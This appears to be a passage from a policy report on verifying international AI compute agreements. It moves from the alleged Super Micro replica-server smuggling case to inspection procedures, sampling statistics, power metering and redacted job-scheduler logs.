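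In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team inspected Company-1's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the team inspected replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

The US Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December. The day before, Sun and others allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer and answered the inspectors' questions.

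Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how they first learned of the scheme. They cited surveillance footage of the preparations for the December visit and described messages among the defendants. They called the December staging "an attempt to pass" the inspection, which leaves open whether the Commerce Department was deceived. The August audit is better evidence that replicas can work, because the team recorded a count of servers that were allegedly fake.

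### What Sun has admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March charges had covered the first three. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reported the plea on 9 October, although EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. Under the agreement, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is due in September 2027.

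Sun's plea settles his guilt on those counts, but it does not establish that every detail of the indictment is true or prove the case against the other two men. Press reports of the plea take their account of the dummy servers from the indictment, not from anything Sun said in court. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. If he goes to trial, his lawyers can challenge the prosecutors' account of the inspections.

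Super Micro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that the men deceived the company. It has cut ties with all three, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August 2026 the company said its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Shareholders are suing the company for allegedly concealing how much it depended on illicit sales to China (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

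### Presence, identity and function

Inspectors can check a server's presence (whether an object of the right size and shape is there), its identity (whether it is the particular server in the records) and its function (whether it works as a server of that type should).

In the alleged scheme, the August team counted objects, which checked only that they were present. A serial number on a sticker identifies a server only if inspectors have some reason to think nobody has moved the sticker. Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone in August tried to switch a server on.

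The diagnosis is partly an inference because, as TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* notes, the indictment does not explain how a physical inspection works. Still, people who relabel non-working replicas presumably expect inspectors to read the labels and not test the machines.

Checking more servers in the same way would not have helped. If all 2,107 servers were replicas with plausible labels, the team could have read every label and found nothing wrong, but testing whether any one server worked would have exposed the deception. Sample size matters more when a host mixes a few replicas in with real servers.

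Stronger checks also ask more of the host:

| Check | What inspectors do | What could still mislead them | What it costs the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Count boxes of the declared size | Empty or non-working boxes | Little beyond the total |
| Labels | Compare serial numbers with records | Moved or copied labels | Clues to where and when it bought the chips |
| Identity | Ask a running chip for cryptographic proof | A real chip answering from somewhere else | A data connection to the server |
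| Function | Run an agreed test computation | A weaker machine that can pass an easy test | Interrupted work and some performance data |

Avellar and Grunewald recognize that someone could forge serial numbers, so they suggest using the numbers for a first screening and then confirming the result by attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it. In a typical version, the inspectors send the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's records. An empty server case can't produce the signature, and replaying an old reply fails because the random number has changed.

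However, a genuine chip in another city could answer over a network. Inspectors could disconnect the server from everything except their own equipment, or time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip less than about 100 km away.

Neither attestation nor timing works on a chip without power, a serious gap here because the servers were supposedly in storage. Another of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals could cover stored chips. US officials would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips were secretly in China would struggle to meet that deadline. The staff receiving the chips would still need training to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers.

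### A sequence for on-site inspections

Avellar and Grunewald use the Super Micro indictment to show what an on-site inspection has to guard against. They propose roughly this sequence for export inspections, which could be announced or unannounced:

1. Before the visit, the company submits its export license, a statement of how it will use the chips, an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, and shipping and receiving records.
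2. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors check these people's credentials on arrival.
3. The inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the numbers reported to the US government and with the site's own equipment records.
4. They physically test equipment to see whether it works.
5. They examine labels and stickers for signs of tampering.
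6. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, save images of the inventory records, and write a report that lists any discrepancies.

The fourth step would have been the most likely to expose the alleged scheme. The second responds directly to the alleged impersonation, but it relies on a list of names from the company, and a buyer willing to present a false law-firm assistant could put that person on the list a week earlier. Inspectors would do better to call the law firm themselves, using a number they had found independently.

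Documents have the same weakness if they all come from the buyer, as the allegedly false leases did. They are more useful when inspectors can check them against physical limits or against records that the buyer doesn't control. A separate case in Taiwan shows how. In August 2026, prosecutors there charged nine people over a plan to export 130 servers, 74 of which reached China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*.

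Focus Taiwan reports that the rules for that sale required the suppliers' staff to inspect the site of any buyer ordering more than eight servers. The defendants allegedly knew that the declared data center lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers and concealed this. At the 10 kW per server assumed for the example site, 130 servers would need 1.3 MW, excluding cooling. An inspector could have asked the electricity company whether the building had that much spare power, without needing access to the servers.

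The Taiwanese prosecutors also accuse an Nvidia manager of helping to get the order approved. If that is true, and if Super Micro's auditor was as "friendly" as US prosecutors claim, some of the people who were supposed to stop the diversions helped carry them out. A checklist does not protect against an inspector who wants the host to pass. Governments could take the choice of inspectors away from the seller and the buyer, and could also send inspectors in teams whose members record their findings separately.

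Nvidia has reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers since the investigations (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). A supplier can impose such checks on its buyers, but a treaty host would negotiate over every step of an inspection. The host would probably object to a foreign government holding photographs and rack maps that showed where its equipment was. Instead, the host's staff could take the photographs at angles the inspectors chose, and both sides could keep them under joint seal at the site.

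### From a warehouse to a running data center

The defendants allegedly used replicas to make inspectors believe that absent servers were present. A treaty violator that exceeded a cap on chips would instead want to hide servers it had, so it would not necessarily use replicas for the same purpose.

Replicas become useful if the agreement requires declared chips to stay where they are. The host of the example site could move the 1,024 servers in one hall to a secret location and leave replicas in the racks. The host would then have 8,192 chips outside the agreement, while the count at the declared site remained correct.

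Dummy servers would be harder to pass off as real in a working data center than in a warehouse. The hall's servers should draw about 10 MW at full load, give off the same amount of heat, and exchange data with the rest of the cluster. Inspectors could notice a cold, silent hall from the doorway. The 2,107 servers in the August audit would have drawn about 21 MW if they had been running, far more than an ordinary warehouse needs. But they were in storage, where servers are supposed to be cold and silent, so this would not have seemed suspicious.

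A state could afford a much better imitation, though. It could buy equipment that drew the right amount of power, or fill the racks with real but older chips. It could also give a false escort genuine identity papers and tell the electricity company what to report, whereas smugglers have to hide from the police. Credential checks and outside records might catch a private company, but they would be weaker evidence against a government, so inspectors would have to rely more on their own tests.

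Attestation has a related problem because it depends on the manufacturer to keep the keys secret and the records accurate. Chinese inspectors at an American site full of Nvidia chips would rely on a company subject to American law, and American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese-made chips. A test computation requires less trust in the manufacturer, since inspectors can choose the problem on the spot and check the answer and the time it took. But the host would have to clear its own work off the server first, and the inspectors would need to be sure that the server in front of them had done the calculation.

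Treaty inspectors would have some advantages over the Commerce Department's. They could stay for days, return regularly, and leave seals and cameras behind. The footage in the Super Micro case suggests that cameras can be valuable, since it allegedly shows preparations that the inspectors were not meant to see. Seals and cameras would matter most during a pause on AI computing, when the real servers would be switched off and a hall of replicas would again look like a hall of real ones.

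## Counting chips and checking the cluster in a shrouded data hall

Several proposals for AI agreements describe how inspectors would check a declared data center. Most would have inspectors count the chips and confirm how they are connected, but the proposals differ on how much else inspectors should see and how much a visit can prove.

Wasil and colleagues ask for the most access. Their long list of checks covers software as well as chips, and inspectors would be present all the time at some sites. There is a precedent for this in private business. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Wasil and colleagues expect a cheating host to hide hardware or doctor its logs, so they would combine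 inspections with other methods.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start with the narrower task of establishing where the chips are. States would declare their data centers and chips, inspectors would confirm that a random sample was present, and cameras and guarded exits would show whether any chips left. Scher and Thiergart think states could start counting chips in under a year and jointly monitor the exits in under two. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years, so inspectors would need physical access until then.

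Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, none of which is a visit by inspectors. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that states could use these last three fairly soon, but that a host could probably circumvent the hardware until developers have done much more work on it. Someone would also have to enter the building to install and check the devices. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, another proposal that relies on monitoring devices, would have inspectors confirm that the devices are correctly installed and wired, without examining the inside of any chip.

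*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Inspectors would examine the building and its hardware thoroughly at the start. They would return when the host replaced equipment, when the other side demanded a visit, or at random. Seals and sensors would cover the time between visits. Harack and colleagues rule out frequent full inspections because there are too many chips. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, according to a study they cite.

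They add that, before and during negotiations, someone would have to devise equivalents for AI hardware of the covers and access limits used in nuclear inspections. The example site shows what these might look like.

### A visit to the example site

Before the visit, the host hands over a declaration and a floor plan. The declaration gives the number of halls, racks, servers and chips, and the size, weight and power draw of a standard server. The plan shows the main power lines, the cooling pipes and every room, including any the host wants to keep closed.

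The team first uses a laser distance meter to look for unexplained space and check whether the plan accounts for the whole building. If the host had 5% more servers than it declared, the 154 extra servers would fill 77 racks at two per rack. Those racks would need about 190 square meters, assuming each takes up 2.5 square meters including its share of the aisles. Packing four servers into each rack would halve that area.

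A hidden room is easier to find by its power and cooling. The 154 servers draw about 1.5 MW and give off as much heat. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10°C, about 37 liters must flow through the room every second, which takes a pipe roughly 15 cm across. Inspectors should therefore follow the pipes and power lines as well as measure the walls. They can also use this evidence to clear a room that the host wants to keep closed, because a room with only office sockets and ordinary air conditioning cannot run 154 AI servers.

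The team then follows the agreed route down every aisle. At ten seconds a rack, a pair of inspectors can count the boxes in all 1,536 racks in a little over four hours, so they can save sampling for slower checks. Each inspector has an escort, and the host's technicians open any doors and move any equipment.

Most of the covers resemble those in paragraph 48 of the chemical weapons rules, but a sheet over a whole rack could hide extra servers. An eight-chip server is typically about 35 cm tall and a rack about 2 meters, so a rack holding two servers has room for three more. The host should therefore cover each box separately and leave the gaps open.

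| Item | What the host covers | What stays visible | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens and consoles | Everything; staff log off and switch them off | That a console is there | The count needs nothing on the screen |
| Server boxes | Front panels and activity lights | Outline, power cords and the gaps between boxes | Inspectors must be able to count the boxes |
| Asset labels | Customer names, purchase codes and, outside the sample, serial numbers | A temporary number for each server | Inspectors must be able to match a box to the register |
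| Cooling | Parts inside the servers, pump settings | Pipe routes and sizes, number of cooling units | Hidden servers need cooling too |
| Storage | Drive labels and status lights | Outline of each rack; the inside of a few that inspectors choose | A storage rack could hold AI servers |
| Network | Port labels, switch settings | Cable routes, and the number of cables at agreed points | Cables show how many chips can work together |

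The team may carry flashlights, distance meters and a scale, but must leave phones and radios outside. The scale can show whether a covered server has the declared weight, although a host could add ballast to a replica. Power meters need a limit on how much detail they record. Harack and colleagues warn that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a running AI model even when the chip's security features protect it, but they see no such danger in aggregated readings. The host could therefore allow meters that store only 15-minute averages.

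Next, the two sides draw the servers for closer examination. Each side secretly writes down a number from 1 to 3,072. They reveal both numbers together, add them, and subtract 3,072 if the total exceeds it. The result identifies a server, and neither side can control the result without knowing the other's number. The sides repeat the draw until they have enough servers. The host may need time to save its work before stopping a server. Meanwhile, an inspector watches or seals the rack so that nobody can replace the server before the team checks its identity and function.

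At the exit, the host reads the inspectors' notes, and any photographs stay at the site under joint seal. Both sides sign the count and a list of discrepancies and refusals. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an inspection report also contain explanations of any discrepancies, proposed corrections, and recommendations for further review.

### Following the cables

Inspectors also need to know how many chips can work together at high speed. Large clusters often use a network called a fat tree, in which chips connect to a first layer of switches, the first layer connects to a second, and the second to a third. For every chip to reach every other at full speed, each layer needs as much capacity as the one below it.

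Suppose each chip has one network port and each switch has 64. A first-layer switch uses 32 ports for chips and 32 for the layer above. A hall of 8,192 chips then needs 256 switches in the first layer, 256 in the second and 128 in the third, or 640 altogether. Far fewer switches would suggest that the chips in the hall can't all exchange data at full speed.

However, counting switches does not show whether the three halls are joined, because three separate halls need 1,920 switches (3 × 640), the same number as one full-speed cluster of 24,576 chips. The cables to the third layer would differ. If the host joined the halls and divided the third-layer switches equally among them, about two-thirds of those cables, or roughly 16,000, would run between halls. Even at a seventh of full capacity, the ratio between pods in Meta's clusters, more than 2,000 would. Halls that share only a management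 network might need a few dozen cables between them.

Under the invented cap of 10,000 chips per cluster, inspectors could learn most of what they need by examining the cable openings in the walls between halls. They would also have to check the equipment at each end of a cable, because one optical fiber can carry several connections at once. Seals on the unused openings would guard against cables being added after the visit.

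Scher and Thiergart suggest a stricter arrangement, in which the host divides its chips into small pods, perhaps of 128 chips each. Chips in the same pod have fast links, but each pod has only a slow connection to everything else. The example site would have 192 pods of 16 servers each. The pods could still be used to answer users' questions, but training a large model across them would be difficult, because they would have to exchange gradients, the corrections computed at each training step, over the slow connections.

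For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the gradients take up 810 gigabytes, as much space as the weights. Sending the gradients once over a pod's outside connection would take 1.8 hours if the connection carried one gigabit a second. Sending 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text a second, at about four bytes each, would use less than 1% of that connection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise includes limits on communication between chips to allow the use of existing models but prevent training.

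Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits might stop working if developers change how they train models, for example so that pods can exchange gradients less often. The limits might also prevent permitted work with images and video. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case for verification, in which developers will be able to train a model across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. In that case, separating the halls would achieve little, and inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

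An expert can learn other things from the cabling. Unused ports may show how much the host plans to expand. The cables to storage indicate how fast the host can save copies of a model, and the fibers leaving the site may reveal links to other data centers. If many connections pass through one cabinet, the cabling can also reveal its location, which would help a saboteur.

How much inspectors see depends on the rule they are checking. Under a cap that treats each hall as a unit, the host can keep most of the network covered and show the walls between halls. Under the stricter limit of 128-chip pods, it has to show the connections of all 192 pods, which reveals much of its network design.

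### How many servers to examine

Suppose that 5% of the declared servers are not as declared, perhaps because they are replicas or contain 16 chips instead of eight. Each random check has a 95% chance of picking a good server, so the chance that *n* checks all pick good servers is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 checks this is about 5%, which gives the team about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad server.

That calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize a bad server when they examine it. If they recognize one only half the time, each check has a 2.5% chance of exposing the violation (5% × 50%). The chance that all n checks fail is then 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 119 checks.

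If a share *p* of the servers is bad and a check recognizes a bad one with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. For small violations, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 3/(*pd*) checks. If replicas pass every test, as they could if inspectors only read labels, *d* is zero and inspectors will not find them however many servers they check.

| Share of servers not as declared | Checks needed if each recognizes every bad server | Checks needed if each recognizes half |
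|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

These figures hardly depend on the size of the site. A data center ten times as large would also need 59 checks to detect a 5% violation, which makes inspecting millions of chips more manageable. The formula allows the same server to be selected twice, and excluding repeats reduces the number of checks at the example site by about one out of 59. If each check took 20 minutes, one pair of inspectors would need about 20 hours for 59 servers and 40 hours for 119.

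Small violations are much harder to find. If only three of the 3,072 servers were bad, the team would have to examine about 1,940 for a 95% chance of finding one. Negotiators therefore need to decide the smallest violation that matters, and whether that limit applies to the whole site or to each hall, before they set the sample size. To reach the same confidence about each hall, the team would need 59 checks per hall, or 177 in total.

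A host with 5% bad servers would produce a clean sample fewer than one time in 20, but a host with 1% bad servers (31 servers, or 248 chips) would produce one about 55% of the time. A clean sample therefore does not mean there is a 95% probability that the host is complying.

Honest hosts also have broken servers. If 1% of the servers were awaiting repair (again an assumed figure), a sample of 59 would include at least one about 45% of the time. The host should list its broken servers before the draw so that inspectors don't mistake a dead machine for a replica. Inspectors would then have to examine some of the listed servers too, or the host could hide replicas by listing them as broken.

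### Servers that are not on the list

Even a perfect test of every declared server would not reveal undeclared ones. Suppose the host has 30,000 chips, 5,424 more than it declared, and keeps the extra 678 servers in another building. All 3,072 declared servers could still pass. Inspectors can reduce this risk inside the fence by choosing places to inspect instead of servers from the declared list. They might pick random points on the floor plan and ask to see whatever is there, including storage racks and workshops.

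Inspectors need other sources for anything outside the site. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring known data centers, objected that the design would fail if a government and its companies could build a data center without the other side knowing. The reply accepted that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the design's scope.

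Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and Scher and Thiergart would track new chips starting at those factories. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because there are tens of thousands of data centers and only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. They think a search might work if the violation required more than about 50,000 chips in one place, twice as many as the example site has.

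Satellite images can give inspectors a reason to question a declaration, although they can't show how many chips are inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied Khazna's site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Images of these sites showed activity that did not match what the companies had announced.

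### Checking the count against the power

Inspectors can look for hidden servers at the declared site by measuring its electricity use. The 3,072 declared servers draw about 31 MW at full load, and 5% more servers would add about 1.5 MW. Good electricity meters are typically accurate to within about 0.5%. Even if the whole measuring system were off by 1%, the error would be about 0.3 MW, a fifth of what the extra servers would draw.

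Normal changes in the workload are a much bigger problem. If the declared servers ran at 70% to 90% of full power (an assumed range), their total draw would vary between about 21.5 and 27.6 MW. That 6 MW range is four times the draw of the hidden servers. The host could also hide the extra draw by slowing every server slightly, since 3,226 servers at 9.5 kW draw about as much as 3,072 at 10 kW.

Cooling adds to the uncertainty. Suppose it uses a quarter as much electricity as the servers, or 7.7 MW. If the weather changed the cooling load by a fifth, the site's total would change by 1.5 MW, as much as the hidden servers use. One meter on the site's main supply would therefore miss a 5% violation most of the time.

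Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's total computing from its energy use, but they expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. A training run that matters can also use little energy compared with a whole site. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 150 kW, which is what 15 of the example site's servers draw.

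Inspectors could improve the check by metering the electricity that enters each hall, excluding cooling, and comparing it with the sum of the readings from the declared racks, after allowing for network equipment and losses. This resembles the uranium balance at an enrichment plant. If each side of the comparison has a 1% error, the combined error might be 0.6 MW across the site, so an unexplained 1.5 MW would still stand out.

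Meters on individual racks could also reveal extra servers in declared racks. A rack with two servers should draw at most 20 kW, while one with three could draw 30 kW. This 50% difference is easier to distinguish from normal variation than a 5% difference. Continuous readings from every rack would show when and where the host was busy, but the host could agree to release only each rack's highest 15-minute average for the month.

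The host could switch off its hidden servers during a visit, and none of these measurements would detect them. The meters therefore need to stay in place after the inspectors leave. The host could also power a hidden room from its own generators or a separate line, so inspectors need to trace every source of power to the building before relying on the readings.

### What experts could infer

A host might object that covers and coarse measurements give too little protection against trained observers. A network engineer can learn a good deal from a row of cables, and AI systems could combine years of inspection notes with other information. Harack and colleagues, however, think it "exceedingly unlikely" that someone using only human senses would learn anything highly sensitive during a visit to a data center. Inspectors would see the layout, the hardware and its connections, which they are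 there to inspect.

The War on the Rocks essay on monitoring treats some of the same facts as sensitive. It argues that a rival could use chip inventories, connections and patterns of use to learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. Analysts could combine even a narrow finding with satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and supply records.

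The two arguments are largely about different secrets. Harack and colleagues are convincing about model weights and code, which nobody can read by standing in an aisle. The essay is more convincing about a country's computing capacity, which is close to what the inspectors have to measure.

But much of that information is in the declaration, which a rival can read without visiting. Suppose the example site's 24,576 chips perform like Nvidia's H100 and achieve 40% of their peak speed. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model, so an analyst can calculate that the site could repeat the job in about 45 days. Satellite images and building permits provide more information. When the host decides what to cover, it should consider what a rival could learn only from the visit.

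The most sensitive information inspectors could gain is probably technical details, such as an unusual cooling design or network layout, and changes between visits. The host can cover the technical details, but changes are harder to hide from inspectors who keep returning. For those, the two sides can agree to report only whether the site is still within its limits.

The essay's own remedy is "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The host of the example site can do this for notes, photographs and meter readings, but not for the inspectors' memories. It could ask for inspectors with less expertise, but they would also be worse at recognizing a fake server. Dividing the work would be a better compromise. The specialists who open servers would never see the network, and those who trace cables would never see inside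 a server. The team could still combine their findings, but no single expert would have seen the whole design.

The essay admits that whether filtering would work against a determined state is still conjecture. A host can also leave less for inspectors to find. Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI chips in the same place as military hardware or other sensitive equipment, because every inspection of the chips would then bring foreign visitors close to it.

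## Reading job-scheduler logs with the sensitive fields removed

Inspectors can learn what a data center could do by counting chips and tracing cables, but to learn what it has done, they would start with the scheduler log, which has an entry for each job. Parts of each entry may be trade secrets, so the host would want to remove or encode them before sharing the log. Companies and laboratories have released logs in this form for years, mostly to help researchers design better schedulers, and these releases give some idea of how informative a redacted log can be.

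### Sorting the fields

Slurm assigns chips to a job and frees them when the job ends. It can keep every log entry in a permanent database. Operators more often use Kubernetes for services that run indefinitely, such as a chatbot, and by default it discards much of its history. Before the first inspection, the two sides would need to check that the operator saves that history.

Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, describe how they prepared a Slurm log for release. They kept the number of servers and chips each job used, its start and end times, and whether it succeeded. They deleted job names and working directories, and replaced job IDs, user IDs and server names with codes. A similar division would suit an inspection:

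| Field | Why inspectors want it | What the host hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated | To add up chip time | The number |
| Start and end | To add up chip time | Times, perhaps rounded to the hour |
| Servers used | To check the entry against a real machine | The temporary numbers from the site visit |
| Final state | To recognize a restarted job | Completed, failed or canceled |
| User and project | To link the jobs of one training run | A code that stays the same across entries |
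| Priority and waiting time | Little use | Nothing, since they show which work the host considers urgent |
| Job name, model name, command line, file paths | To identify the work | Nothing, unless the two sides agree to open an entry |

The host should delete the last group of fields rather than try to edit them, because people type whatever they like into a job name and a search for forbidden words will miss some sensitive details.

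Users and projects need codes because deleting their names entirely would remove too much information. *Pseudonymization at Scale* (Maheshwari, Skluzacek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory handled two years of usage data from its Summit supercomputer. The laboratory gave each user and project a consistent pseudonym and kept a map back to the real names. If it had deleted all identities, readers could still have counted jobs per day, but not jobs per project. The host of the example site could store such a map under joint seal and consult it if someone disputed an entry.

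The host also has to prevent people from guessing which user each code stands for. If it only ran each user name through a standard formula, anyone with a staff list could do the same and look for matches. Samsi and colleagues added a constant string to each name before encoding it and chose not to publish the details.

### What redacted logs still reveal

An inspector needs little more for the checks below than when and where each job ran, for how long, and on how many chips. Microsoft released these same details with *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019).

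A later release from Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to what inspectors would face. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 at the Acme data center, where two clusters with 4,704 chips in total were used to develop language models. In the Kalos cluster, pretraining (the longest and most expensive stage of training) made up 3.2% of jobs but used 94.0% of the chip time. Evaluation jobs, which test partly trained models, made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of the chip time. An evaluation typically needed fewer than four chips, while pretraining jobs often needed more than 100.

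An inspector looking for large training runs at Kalos could therefore have ignored almost the whole log. To protect its secrets, the host could itemize only jobs of 256 chips or more and report the rest as a daily total. Inspectors would lose the details of over 93% of jobs but still see more than 96% of the chip time. A cheating host might split a large run into jobs of 255 chips to hide it in the daily total, so inspectors should ask for the details whenever that total rises sharply.

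However, the laboratory knew which jobs were which partly from their names, a field that the host of an inspection would hide. Kalos also did no serving, which the laboratory did on a separate cluster. At a site that both trains and serves, a block of 2,000 chips could be doing either, and the log alone may be little help in telling which. *OmniPilot* (2026) searched 500,000 entries in a shared cluster's Slurm database and could identify only 903 that looked like jobs running vLLM, a common program for serving models. The database did not record which model a job used, and the researchers did not read the job scripts, to protect users' privacy. Perhaps few people were serving models on that cluster, but the researchers concluded that they could not build their planned performance adviser from such records.

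Some hidden details are easier to recover than the publisher may have intended. Alibaba disguised the dates in a 2020 log by subtracting a constant from every time. According to the notes to *cluster trace gpu v2020*, the altered times keep the correct weekday and time of day, so the constant must be a whole number of weeks. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025), which uses the log, gives the collection period as July and August 2020. That leaves only a few possible values for the constant, and one event with a known date would settle which is right.

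Publishers also disagree about what is sensitive. For a 2023 log from a cluster of more than 800 servers, Alibaba hid the identities of users and tenants but released the type of model in each job, such as GPT or Llama. A company under inspection by a rival state would probably rather hide the model types and release the identities.

*Obfuscatory obscanturism*, a 2012 paper by Reiss and Hellerstein at Google, warned that companies releasing logs could repeat the mistake of the Netflix Prize. Netflix had removed customers' names from a set of film ratings, but researchers identified some customers by comparing the ratings with public reviews. Similarly, analysts could identify a large job by matching its dates to a model's release, or train software to recognize jobs. *The Case for the Anonymization of Offloaded Computation* (2023) tests defenses against attackers who train such software,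 partly using records of Alibaba's batch jobs. A state with its own AI data centers would have plenty of training data, since it knows what its own jobs were.

### Balancing the month

Over a 30-day month (720 hours), the example site's 24,576 chips provide 17.7 million chip-hours. At every moment, each chip is working on a job, idle or out of service, so the three must add up to the total. An invented month might look like this:

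| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | What could test the entry |
|---|---|---|
| One training run on 16,384 chips | 11.80 | Network traffic; records of failures |
| Serving | 4.10 | Network traffic; customers' bills |
| Smaller jobs | 0.90 | Opening a sample of entries |
| Idle | 0.71 | Power readings |
| Under repair | 0.18 | Repair records; looking at the server |
| Total | 17.69 | The chip count |

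The arithmetic works only if the log lists whole chips and no chip is counted twice. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) describes a cluster where this is easy, because each job has exclusive use of its chips and large jobs never share a server. Some other schedulers let several jobs share a chip. Jobs in Alibaba's 2020 log, for example, requested an average of 0.7 chips each. Inspectors at such a site would need a rule for dividing a shared chip's hours between jobs.

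Figures that add up to the total prove little by themselves. If the host calculates idle time by subtracting everything else from the total, the figures will always add up, whatever the chips were doing. The host has to record idle time and repairs separately for each server so that inspectors can compare them with other evidence.

Suppose the host secretly trained a model on 1,000 chips all month. That would take 0.72 million chip-hours, about as much as all the idle time in the table. The host could hide the run by doubling its declared idle time, which would still be only 8% of the total. That share would not look odd, since around 30% of chips at Acme were idle. Honest operators can have a lot of idle time because free chips may be scattered in groups too small for the next large job. At 30%, the example site would have 5.3 million idle chip-hours a month, enough to hide a run on more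 than 7,000 chips. Idle time is therefore the entry that most needs an outside check.

### Estimating the size of a run

Some proposed agreements would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Avellar and Grunewald give the usual formula, which multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed it achieves. If each chip in the large run above achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total would be

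16,384 chips × 2,592,000 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is a little under half of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Only the first two numbers come from the log. The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak of an Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. At 30%, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 2.1 × 10²⁵. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H100's peak, which widens the range further. The host may also consider its efficiency secret.

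Inspectors can avoid asking about efficiency by assuming the chips ran at their highest possible speed. For this run, that gives about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the host would be within a limit of 10²⁶. If the limit were 2 × 10²⁵, inspectors could not tell from the log whether the run complied. Negotiators could instead set the limit in chip-hours for each type of chip, which the log shows directly, but they would have to revise it as chips and training methods improved.

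Inspectors also have to reassemble a long run from separate log entries, because a job that fails usually reappears in the log as a new one. At Acme, fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day, and frequent failures kept even pretraining jobs short. At the rate of interruptions Meta reported for Llama 3, a 30-day run would stop about 230 times. If each restart created a new entry, the average entry would account for about 7 × 10²² operations, and no single entry would look unusual.

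The project code lets inspectors add up the jobs that belong to the same project. A dishonest host could change the code at every restart, but would find it harder to disguise a series of jobs that kept starting on the same 2,048 servers within minutes of each other. Inspectors should group the entries by server and start time as well as by code.

This method cannot detect small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models took no more than about 10²¹ operations to develop. At the speed assumed here, 10²¹ operations take about 700 chip-hours, or 0.004% of the example site's monthly chip-hours. Verifying an agreement that restricted research as well as large runs would require other evidence.

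### Committing to the log before the questions

If the host knew which entries inspectors wanted to see, it could rewrite only those. To prevent this, the host would make a commitment every night by giving inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete log before anyone chose what to examine. A common type is 32 bytes long. It changes if anyone alters a single character of the log, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different log with the same fingerprint.

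With a design called a Merkle tree, the host can later open one field without opening the rest:

1. The host attaches a secret random number to every field of every entry and fingerprints each pair. Without the random number, inspectors could guess a user's name and test the guess.
2. It joins the fingerprints two by two, fingerprints each pair again, and repeats this until only one is left. Inspectors receive that final fingerprint and the number of entries.
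3. The two sides draw the sample jointly, as they do when choosing servers to open.
4. For each chosen field, the host reveals the contents, the random number, and the neighboring fingerprints at each step up the tree.
5. Inspectors recalculate the final fingerprint and compare it with the one they already hold.

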